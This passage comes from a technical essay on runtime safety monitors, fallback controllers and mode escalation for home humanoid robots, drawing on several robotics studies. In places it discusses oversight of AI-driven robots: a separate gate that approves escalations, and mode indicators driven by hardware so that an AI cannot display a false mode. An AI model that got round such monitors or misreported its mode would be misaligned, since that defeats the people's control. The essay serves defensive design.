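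The robot has two fallbacks. One drives at 1.0 m/s and has the larger region, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The monitor lets the capable controller continue if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the robot may switch to a fallback that recovers faster but never back to one that recovers more slowly, so it can't alternate between them endlessly. It returns to the capable controller only when it is well inside the core region.

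Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the equations they had used for the proofs. They made its steering turn the wrong way for 3 seconds, and in 4,000 runs the robot never went more than 0.982 m from the path, even though the monitor looked only one cycle (0.05 s) ahead. On the real robot, with the same kind of fault, looking one cycle ahead did not work at all.

| Prediction on the real robot | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
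|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Each row is the total for all three setups (each fallback alone and both together) on circles of three sizes. Theory and practice differed because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. A longer prediction compensates by making the monitor switch earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, so the real robot's safety depends on testing rather than on the proof.

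All three violations at 0.50 s happened with both fallbacks in use. Each fallback alone had none in more than 40 interventions. Jäger and colleagues found that the violations occurred when the system switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Three cases are few, but they are an example of two controllers that were safe separately but unsafe together.

The system also supervised a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With a prediction of 0.60 s, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of an urban test path in all three runs, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second. This is encouraging for learned controllers, but three runs on one route are too few to tell how the system would handle rare situations.

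### Switching while there is still time

Jäger and colleagues' monitor treats the switch as instantaneous. Real handovers take time, so a robot may need to start one well before it reaches the edge of the safe region. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that plans the switch in advance.

They start with a trusted recovery behaviour, such as following a cautious route, and certify a tube around it. From anywhere in the tube, the recovery behaviour brings the robot back towards the cautious route at a known rate. If $L$ is the robot's distance from that route (measured in a way that includes speed), $\gamma$ the rate of recovery, and $\bar d$ the strongest disturbance, then $t$ seconds after the switch

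$$L(t) \le e^{-\gamma t} L(0) + \frac{\bar d}{\gamma}\left(1 - e^{-\gamma t}\right)$$

This holds as long as $\bar d \le \gamma r$, where $r$ is the radius of the tube. In an invented example with a radius of 10 cm and a rate of 2 per second, this condition allows a steady disturbance of up to 20 cm/s. If the disturbance is 10 cm/s, the error eventually falls to 5 cm or less.

The monitor predicts the robot's path under the capable controller and finds when the robot would first leave the tube. Switching at any time before then is safe, so the monitor gives priority to moments when the robot is near the cautious route, when recovery would help more than carrying on, and when the two controllers are giving similar commands, which avoids a jerk. Until the switch, the capable controller's commands go through unchanged.

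Berrueta and colleagues simulated a small drone flying past an obstacle whose exact size it didn't know. With their method, the drone reached the goal in all 20 trials and took 5.2 s on average. A competing method, which constantly blends the capable controller's commands with those of a backup, also succeeded every time but took 6.7 s. It kept the drone at least 23 cm from the obstacle, compared with 15 cm, and some people would accept the slower flight for the extra clearance. A third method crashed in all 20 trials, but it was given an obstacle radius of 30 cm when the real ones were at least 66 cm, so its failure shows mainly that a safety filter needs correct information.

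The hardware test used a full-size racing car on a wet track at up to 20 m/s. The car followed an aggressive racing line, with a cautious line as its recovery behaviour. Switching between planners took about half a second, in which the car could travel 10 m, so the monitor checked where the car would be at the end of the switch. The planners had a 5 s horizon. In one corner, the monitor predicted a violation in 1.68 s and scheduled the switch to happen in 0.75 s, which was 0.93 s before the predicted violation.

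The car recovered eight times in 30 minutes. A method with this much mathematics rarely works on a machine that size in the rain. But eight recoveries are a small sample, and the car used simplified calculations instead of the exact ones in the proofs.

The guarantee also covers one switch in one direction. Berrueta and colleagues leave a certified return to the aggressive mode for future work.

### What the guarantees assume

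Both methods need a model of how the robot behaves under the fallback, but not under the capable controller. For a home humanoid, the main obstacle is therefore certifying a fallback for the whole body, rather than the robot's reliance on a learned model. Certifying that fallback is much harder than certifying one for a car or a cart.

Verifying a fallback is harder for a humanoid partly because a humanoid has more possible states. Jäger and colleagues described their robot's error with two numbers, its distance from the path and its heading, and verifying one fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop. A humanoid with 30 joints needs at least 60 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each number into 10 ranges gives 100 cells for two numbers and $10^{60}$ for 60. Berrueta and colleagues avoided such a grid by using tubes, but they also reduced the racing car problem to two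 numbers, the sideways error and its rate of change. Nobody has shown that two numbers are enough for a humanoid that is carrying a laundry basket and has one foot on a rug.

A model of walking also has to assume how much friction the floor provides and when each foot will touch it, and both change in a house with socks and wet tiles. Jäger and colleagues could make up for wheel slip by looking further ahead, but this works less well for legged robots because, in the pendulum model, any error in the balance offset grows about tenfold in 0.75 s. If the sensors misjudge the offset by 1 cm, the prediction for 0.75 s later is off by about 10 cm.

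The time a switch takes is a similar problem. In the half second that the racing car needed for its handover, a humanoid's offset would grow from 5 cm to 24 cm. Its balance controller would have to keep running while other software changed. This is possible if balance has its own layer, as in the three-layer design of *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. If one learned model controls the whole body, including balance, the fallback has to take over everything at once.

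People near the robot make it even harder to change mode safely. A proof for a cart on a path can assume a fixed safety limit, but a person can walk into the space where the robot was about to put its foot, or grab its arm for support. A disturbance bound $\bar d$ that includes an adult leaning on the robot would be so large that the tube might have no room left for ordinary movement.

For some tasks, the hardest assumption to meet is that a safe fallback exists. If a robot is helping somebody down the stairs, standing still may leave the person off balance, and letting go is worse. The same problem affects conversation, where silence is not a safe fallback if the person has just said that she wants to die. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies ideas from Simplex to language models, using an observer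 that checks a model's replies and can filter or redirect them. The researchers used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They claim no absolute guarantee, since a program can only estimate the state of a conversation, and social norms are difficult to turn into rules.

### Moving up and moving down

Most of this theory concerns a switch from a capable controller to a safer one. In a robot with graded modes, however, a low mode isn't automatically a good fallback. Its limits on force and speed leave the robot less able to recover, which shrinks the mode's region of attraction.

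The industrial robot standard, for example, sets a light-duty speed limit of 250 mm/s. In the pendulum model, the balance offset from the pressure point grows at a speed of $\omega b$, which exceeds 250 mm/s once the offset passes 8 cm. If a low mode applied this limit to the legs as well as the arms, the offset would grow faster beyond that point than the foot could move to correct it. The low mode should limit the arms and the walking speed but let the legs move fast when the robot is about to fall.

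A robot should steady its body before it switches to a lower mode, just as it has to put down a hot pan before it loses the use of its arms. It first slows down and gets both feet on the floor while it still has the higher mode's strength. The limits come down only when its state is inside the lower mode's region of attraction.

Escalation has been studied much less. One of the few worked-out examples is Jäger and colleagues' rule for returning control to the capable controller. They argue that switching inside the core region is stable because a single Lyapunov function decreases there under the fallback controller. The argument does not cover the capable controller, which has no such proof. After the return, the monitor protects the robot because it keeps checking and can switch back to the fallback.

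A graded robot could follow the same principle. Before raising any limit, it would confirm that the higher mode has a working fallback that the robot can use from its current state. This is difficult for the home humanoid because it rests in a chair, so nearly every escalation to household work starts with standing up. Once its hips have left the seat, the robot has no stable pose until its weight is over its feet. Dropping back into the chair is an acceptable fallback if the chair is still there and empty.

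Raising a limit can also cause a sudden movement. Many robot arms behave like a spring that pulls the hand towards a target, with a force equal to the stiffness times the remaining distance. Suppose the hand rests against somebody's shoulder, 5 cm short of its target. At a stiffness of 200 N/m, it presses with 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water. If a new mode raises the stiffness to 1,500 N/m, the force jumps to 75 N without any command to move.

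The usual precaution is to reset the target to the hand's present position before the change and then increase the stiffness gradually. If the 10 N force was holding something up, the controller has to supply that force separately, or the hand will sag. During household work, the robot can take a few seconds to do this. In an emergency it has less time, and it also has to stand up, start walking and raise its limits.

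## Who may raise the mode and how people know which mode is on

Before the robot can stand up and hurry to the bathroom, somebody or something has to authorise the higher limits. This could be the robot itself, the user, a remote operator or the manufacturer. Any of them can be slow, mistaken, absent or impersonated.

| Holder | Slow | Mistaken | Absent | Impersonated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Acts after the moment when it could have helped | Takes strength it doesn't need, or overlooks a fall | Has crashed or run out of power, so people must help each other | False readings or altered software cause an escalation nobody wanted |
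| User | The pan burns while the robot waits for an answer | Approves a risky lift, or refuses help she needs | Is out, asleep or unconscious, and no limit rises | A visitor, a child or the television gives the order |
| Remote operator | The robot waits in a queue | Misjudges a room seen through one camera | Has lost the connection, or nobody is on shift | A stranger controls a strong machine in somebody's home |
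| Manufacturer | A change takes days or weeks | Sends the same error to every robot it has sold | Has closed, and the limits stay where they are | One false command could reach all its robots |

The robot is usually the quickest of the four, but the limits exist partly because its judgement isn't good enough to go unchecked. A sensible compromise is to let its planner request a higher mode and leave the decision to a separate program with fixed rules, like the software gate that checks individual movements.

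The manufacturer is better placed to set each mode's maximum than to approve individual mode changes, because it knows the motors best but doesn't know what is happening around the robot. Raising the mode in everyday use shouldn't depend on the manufacturer's servers either. If the company closed, as the maker of the children's robot Moxie did, a humanoid that needed its approval would be stuck in its lowest mode.

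### Easy to lower, harder to raise

Anyone in the room, including a visitor or a child, should be able to lower the mode without a password. A child who lowers it for fun only interrupts a chore, but a child who could raise the limit on force might get somebody hurt. A frightened person also has no time to prove who she is, whereas the robot can usually take a few seconds to check who is asking it to start a chore. China's proposed one-touch switch for turning off emotional functions fits this rule, provided that turning them back on takes more than one touch.

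The rule needs some limits. A robot that is halfway through lifting somebody can't drop to a low mode at once, so a request to lower the mode has to start a safe transition. Only the owner should be able to switch off the fall monitor and emergency calls. Otherwise, an abusive relative could silence the robot by sending it to rest, and the victim would lose a way to call for help. Visitors could fairly object that the monitor watches them too, and a shutter that covers the camera for an hour might be an acceptable compromise.

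A rule that requires the user's approval to raise the mode fails when she is unconscious, because she needs the robot to do more but can't authorise it. The robot then stays in its reduced mode, which adds to the missed escalations that can cancel the benefit of a low default.

One solution is for her to decide while she is still well. She might allow the robot to come into the bathroom if it hears a fall and she doesn't answer two questions within 30 seconds, and to call an ambulance if she still doesn't respond. Many hospital record systems have a similar arrangement, often called "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency and records the access for later review.

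Advance permission suits actions that do little harm if the alarm is false. It is much less suitable for lifting a person, because even with her consent, the robot may not know whether her hip is broken.

A neighbour or a paramedic may arrive before she wakes. Neither has an account on the robot, so under the basic rule they can send it out of the way but can't get it to help carry her. The ambulance dispatcher could perhaps vouch for the crew, but somebody would have to build a connection between the emergency services and robot makers.

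### When the robot and a person can both change the mode

If both the robot and a person can change the mode, each might be able to cover for the other's mistakes. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested this in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, using a small wheeled robot with two autonomy levels. The operator either drove it with a joypad or clicked a point on a map and let the robot drive itself there.

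A switching program compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would have reached. It smoothed the difference $e_t$ so that brief dips wouldn't count:

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

In the first version, the program changed the level whenever $E_t$ exceeded 0.07 m/s. If the robot stopped and the difference jumped from zero to 0.1 m/s, the largest value the program used, $E_t$ would take 20 readings to cross that threshold. Even with this delay, the program switched levels so often in a pilot test that the researchers replaced it with a version that used a less abrupt rule. The new version also did not change the level while the robot was reversing, since a reversing driver is probably getting out of a tight space.

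In the first full experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Sensor noise disrupted the self-driving in one area, and a puzzle about rotated shapes distracted the operator in another. Runs took 374 seconds on average when the operator and the program could both switch modes, compared with 419 when only the operator could. People also rated the task as less work when both could switch.

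But the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, in another experiment in the same arena, so practice may explain part of the gain. The program also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average shared run, which seems too few to explain an improvement of that size.

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, where 12 people searched offices for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. This time the researchers varied the order of the conditions to balance out the effects of practice.

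| Who could change the level | Average time | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joypad only) | 366 s | None |
| Operator | 328 s | 9.1 |
| Operator and program | 350 s | 15.1, of which the program made 3.4 |

Operators who could switch modes were significantly faster than those limited to the joypad. Adding the program brought no significant gain over either arrangement. Chiou and colleagues think the operator and the program overrode each other. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, the program treated this as poor progress and took over, and the operators took control back. Runs in which the program switched modes more often also tended to be slower, although it may have intervened more when an operator was already struggling.

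The program had to wait a couple of seconds between changes, but this didn't stop the conflict. A home robot would need a different rule. Suppose the owner puts the robot into conversation mode because she wants company, and its monitor detects unfinished laundry. The robot may ask once whether to finish it. If she says no, it should not ask again without new evidence, such as water on the floor. Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the operator and the program negotiate. The operator might refuse to hand over control mid-manoeuvre, and the program might insist on a handover in a critical situation. In a robot with a low default, the person's refusal should normally prevail when the change would give the robot more force.

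### When people choose the level themselves

In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people played a caregiver visiting an old person through a remotely controlled robot. Another robot played the old person, in a mock apartment in Sweden. At the lower level of automation, participants steered and the robot slowed down near obstacles. At the higher level, they chose a destination and the robot drove there, but they could take over the steering at any time.

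In the simple task, participants had to find the resident, have a short conversation and drive back. In the complex one, they had to check the front door, the kitchen tap, a charger and the floor.

| Measure | Simple, lower level | Simple, higher level | Complex, lower level | Complex, higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed every part, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| How well they thought they did (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
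| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that the lower level improved performance when the task was complex, but the table supports this only for how well people thought they had done. About half completed the complex task at either level. If a participant at the higher level did most of the task by steering, the researchers counted it as a completion at the lower level, which makes the levels harder still to compare. People may feel more competent when they are steering, even if they perform no better.

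Twelve of the 20 participants switched from the higher level to steering. Some switched because the robot was stuck or had stopped while facing the wrong way, and others because they weren't sure what it was doing. Six returned to the higher level once they had dealt with the problem, and the other six went back and forth until the end. Most participants had a technical background and their average age was 29, so real caregivers might behave differently.

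What people want also depends on the stakes. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, showed 21 adults aged 18 to 34 a video of a household robot and described four versions of it. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one had a professional steering it remotely, and one was under the user's own remote control. Participants rated how much in control they would feel. The researchers' statistical model of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, is roughly

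$$\text{rating} = 3.37 - 0.87A - 2.00T + 0.98AT$$

$A$ is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if a person steers it. $T$ is 1 if a third party, either the manufacturer or a remote professional, programs or steers it. A robot steered by its user scores about 3.4, one taught by its user 2.5, a fully autonomous one 1.5, and one steered by a professional 1.4. If the user trusts the third party, the model adds 1.25, which raises the score of the professionally steered robot to roughly that of the user-taught one.

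Participants in a study by Yang and colleagues mostly preferred one of the two autonomous robots for watering plants or fetching the mail. When the task was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching their own medicine after surgery, they mostly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Some worried about whether they could control it well. The participants were responding to descriptions, so the study didn't test whether people could steer a robot while drowsy from painkillers.

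So people seem to want the most control in risky situations, including some at home where they can't exercise it. Letting owners write the escalation rules themselves might partly solve this problem. The fairly high score for the user-taught robot suggests that they may still feel in control when the robot later acts on those rules, though the survey didn't test this.

### Remote operators as a way to escalate

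A remote operator can let the robot do more while its autonomy level stays low. The operator makes the decisions, as when a 1X employee steers NEO through a chore. This can help when the user is unconscious, because the operator can look at the scene and decide what to do. But it also lets a stranger see into the bathroom through the robot's camera. In Yang and colleagues' survey, over a third of participants raised worries about security or trust, even for tasks involving plants and mail.

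A person watching through a camera can also miss hazards. The complex task in Olatunji and colleagues' study included looking for things the resident might trip over, and the researchers had put one such object on the floor. Only 8 of the 20 participants noticed it at the lower level and 9 at the higher one. A service that relies on remote staff should measure how often they miss hazards before letting them approve a lift.

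Staffing is a further problem. Suppose that one operator is busy for a fraction $\rho = 0.8$ of the time and that a call takes $s = 5$ minutes on average. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times 5 = 20 \text{ minutes}$$

Ten equally busy operators who share a queue would cut the wait to about one minute, and the service could answer emergency calls first. But in a storm, many people would call at once and some robots would lose their connection. The robot therefore needs a plan for when nobody answers, such as calling an ambulance directly.

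One operator can supervise several robots if they rarely need attention. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a field trial, simulating prospecting on the Moon, in which one person supervised five robots and could change their level of autonomy at any time. At the highest level the robots generated tasks and divided them among themselves, at the middle level the operator chose the tasks, and at the lowest level the operator drove the robots. The team finished 82.3% of its tasks even though one robot failed completely.

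Oberacker and colleagues report an autonomy ratio of 86% and an operator workload of "only 78.2%". That workload still seems high given how much the robots did on their own. An operator that busy would have little time to spare if two old people fell on the same evening, and a lunar rover can wait for help much more safely than a person who has fallen.

### Mode confusion and rare calls for help

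Mode confusion, a person's false belief about which mode a machine is in, has long been a problem in aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One explanation investigators took seriously is that the pilots entered "33" to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode where "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

Mistaking a home robot's mode can be dangerous whether the robot is stronger or weaker than people think. A father who thinks the robot is in conversation mode may let his baby crawl around it while its arms are strong enough for household work. An old woman who thinks it is in household work mode may lean on its arm as she gets up. If it is in conversation mode, the arm gives way and she falls. The second error is a particular problem for robots with a low default, because they spend most of their time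 weaker than people have seen them be.

Such errors are more likely when an interface changes mode as a side effect of another action. In Olatunji and colleagues' study, clicking on the map started self-driving, and clicking on the camera picture cancelled it. This is quick once people know it, but someone who clicks on the picture to point at an object may not realise that she has also taken over the steering. For a large robot, a mode change that raises force should require its own deliberate action.

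The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person has little to do for long periods, so she finds it hard to stay alert, and her skills fade from lack of practice. She has to take over when the machine can't handle a situation, which is when the job is hardest and requires the most skill, and she may not know what led up to the problem.

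Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and similar systems, but the description fits a home robot that asks for help only when it can't handle a problem itself. Suppose it has done the laundry without trouble for a year, and one afternoon its arm gets stuck behind the washing machine while water spreads across the floor. The owner has to decide whether the robot should pull harder, and she has never watched it do the job. Professional remote operators have an advantage because they stay in practice by taking difficult calls from many homes, whereas each owner may face one such call a year.

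The robot can simplify the decision for an owner. It could show her a few seconds of video from before the arm got stuck and ask whether to pull harder or hold still while she turns off the water. Answering that is easier than steering the arm with a joypad. The robot could also have her practise lowering and raising its mode during its weekly self-test, when nothing is at stake. Many owners would skip this, as people skip testing their smoke alarms.

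### Showing which mode is on

Preferences about such signals are easier to find than tests of them. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four people in their 70s and 80s about a robotic cabinet with automatic drawers and a robotic cart that carries things. After watching videos, participants wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, and to announce where it was going. One wanted to adjust the speed of the drawers so they wouldn't startle her. Participants were happy for the furniture to come unasked when their hands were full.

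On this basis, Lee and colleagues propose combining speech, lights and previews of the robot's movement. Four people can suggest a design but can't show that it works. In the experiments of Chiou and colleagues, the program already announced each of its changes with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen, and the operators still fought it for control. An announcement tells people what has changed, and they may still disagree with the change or not understand the reason for it. (The alarm was the one that signals engine failure in aircraft, which would be a memorable way to learn that the robot was about to fold towels.)

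In an online study, Kim Baraka, Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso (2016) found that people who watched videos of a mobile robot understood its state better, such as waiting for help or finding its path blocked, when it had informative lights. An operating mode is harder to show with a light, because people need to understand what the robot could do next, and four coloured lights with no labels would be easy to mix up.

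| Signal | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posture, such as sitting with the arms folded in | Rest mode, visible across a room | Can't easily distinguish conversation from household work |
| Light on the chest | Showing the mode continuously | People must learn the colours, and some can't see them |
| Speech | Warning just before a change, with the reason | Irritating 20 times a day, and useless to a deaf person |
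| A slow preparatory movement | Showing that strength or speed is about to rise | Takes time that an emergency may not allow |

A designer would probably combine several signals. The robot could show its mode by posture and light, and speak only when its force is about to rise near somebody. The signals should come from the program or power switch that enforces the mode, because if the AI model chooses the colour of the light, the robot can display conversation mode while its arms are still at full strength.

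The right test would ask people to predict the robot's behaviour. A researcher could stop the robot at random moments and ask whether it would take a heavy pan handed to it, or whether its arm would support a person's weight. Asking only for the mode's name isn't enough, because someone who correctly answers "household work" may still not know that the arm can bruise her. The test should include visitors, who haven't read the manual.

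### Earning a higher level

Permission to raise the mode could also depend on how the robot has behaved so far. *Safe-SDL* (2026) is a safety framework for laboratories where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. It describes six levels of autonomy, from full human control to full autonomy, which present systems can't reach. At Level 2, a person continuously monitors the AI as it works, while at Level 3 the AI works alone within strict boundaries, with a person on standby.

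To move from Level 2 to Level 3, a system needs a long enough record without incidents, "typically hundreds of successful operations". If it has a safety incident or breaks a limit, it automatically drops to a lower level, as in ARC. It can start moving up again only after people have found the cause and checked that the correction works.

A few hundred clean runs prove less than they seem to. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a common rule of thumb for the highest plausible rate:

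$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the low default lost its advantage at about 7 harms per 10,000 transitions. Ruling out that rate would take about 4,300 clean transitions, or seven months at 20 a day.

Clean runs in a low mode may or may not predict performance in a higher one, depending on what the promotion changes. The laboratory system does the same work at Level 3 as at Level 2, but with less supervision, so its Level 2 record is directly relevant. The assessor must also count how often the supervisor stepped in, because her interventions may be the only reason a run was clean.

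Raising force or contact is different. Five hundred conversations show that the robot understands speech and can find its way around the living room, both of which it will need to do in the higher mode. But none of them involved lifting a person, so they provide almost no evidence about how well the robot can do that.

The low mode can also hide errors by making them harmless. Suppose the robot misjudges distances and brushes against people 20 times in those 500 conversations. Nobody minds at 0.1 m/s, so its record stays clean, but at 0.4 m/s the same arm has 16 times the kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. A useful record would therefore count every unintended touch, whether or not it hurt anybody.

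A robot can hardly qualify for the emergency-help mode through use. If its owner needs that help once a year, 300 successful operations would take 300 years. A manufacturer could pool the records of 10,000 robots, although success in a wide hallway is weak evidence that a robot would succeed in a cramped bathroom. Drills with a weighted dummy would provide evidence faster, especially in the home where the robot works. Engineers could also run the higher mode in shadow, as they would a software update, recording what the robot would do without letting it act, though this would test only its decisions and not its grip.

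If this scheme moves from laboratories to homes, a promotion should raise the highest mode the robot may use but leave its default unchanged, so that a promoted robot still goes back to its chair. Automatic demotion also gives people a reason to hide incidents. An owner who depends on the robot to carry her shopping may not report that it bruised her arm if she expects to lose that help for a month. The robot's own record would catch some of these cases, and removing only the function involved in the incident would give her less reason to hide it.

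### Protecting the channel

Any mechanism for raising the mode is an obvious target for attack, because anyone who controls it can increase the robot's strength. It needs at least authentication, a log and a time limit.

Authentication, which establishes who is asking, should be stricter for riskier requests. A familiar voice may be enough to start the laundry, while raising the limit on force near a person might require the owner's phone or a physical key. Strict checks can cause harm in an emergency, because a woman having a stroke may not remember a code. A button inside the home is a reasonable compromise, since pressing it proves that somebody is there. It should unlock only the emergency actions she approved in advance.

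A command can be unsafe even when it comes from an authorised user. Some laboratories let customers run biological experiments remotely. According to *Safe-SDL*, platforms such as Emerald Cloud Lab authenticate users, encrypt the connection, and check each command against the experiment that the laboratory has authorised. A home robot could likewise refuse a command that exceeds the current mode's limits, even if it has verified that the command came from its owner.

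The manufacturer may lower the limits of every robot on its own if it finds a defect. Raising them should also require approval from someone in each home, so that a person who steals one company password can't make thousands of robots stronger at once.

The log should record who asked for the change, what reason they gave, which limits rose and when they came down. *Safe-SDL* signs its logs cryptographically and stores them so that nobody can alter them. That is useful in a home too, where the owner and the manufacturer may disagree about who approved a lift that went wrong. The log would also show when people are at home or ill, so it should leave out video where possible, and the owner should decide who may read it outside an investigation.

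A time limit ends a permission that someone forgets to cancel. If the owner raises the mode at noon to move a wardrobe and then goes out, the robot shouldn't still have that strength when the children come home from school. If the robot is holding the wardrobe when the time runs out, it should begin a safe return to the lower mode by first putting the wardrobe on the floor. During an emergency, the extra force can expire after a few minutes unless a person renews it, but the camera and the call to the ambulance should stay on until somebody arrives.
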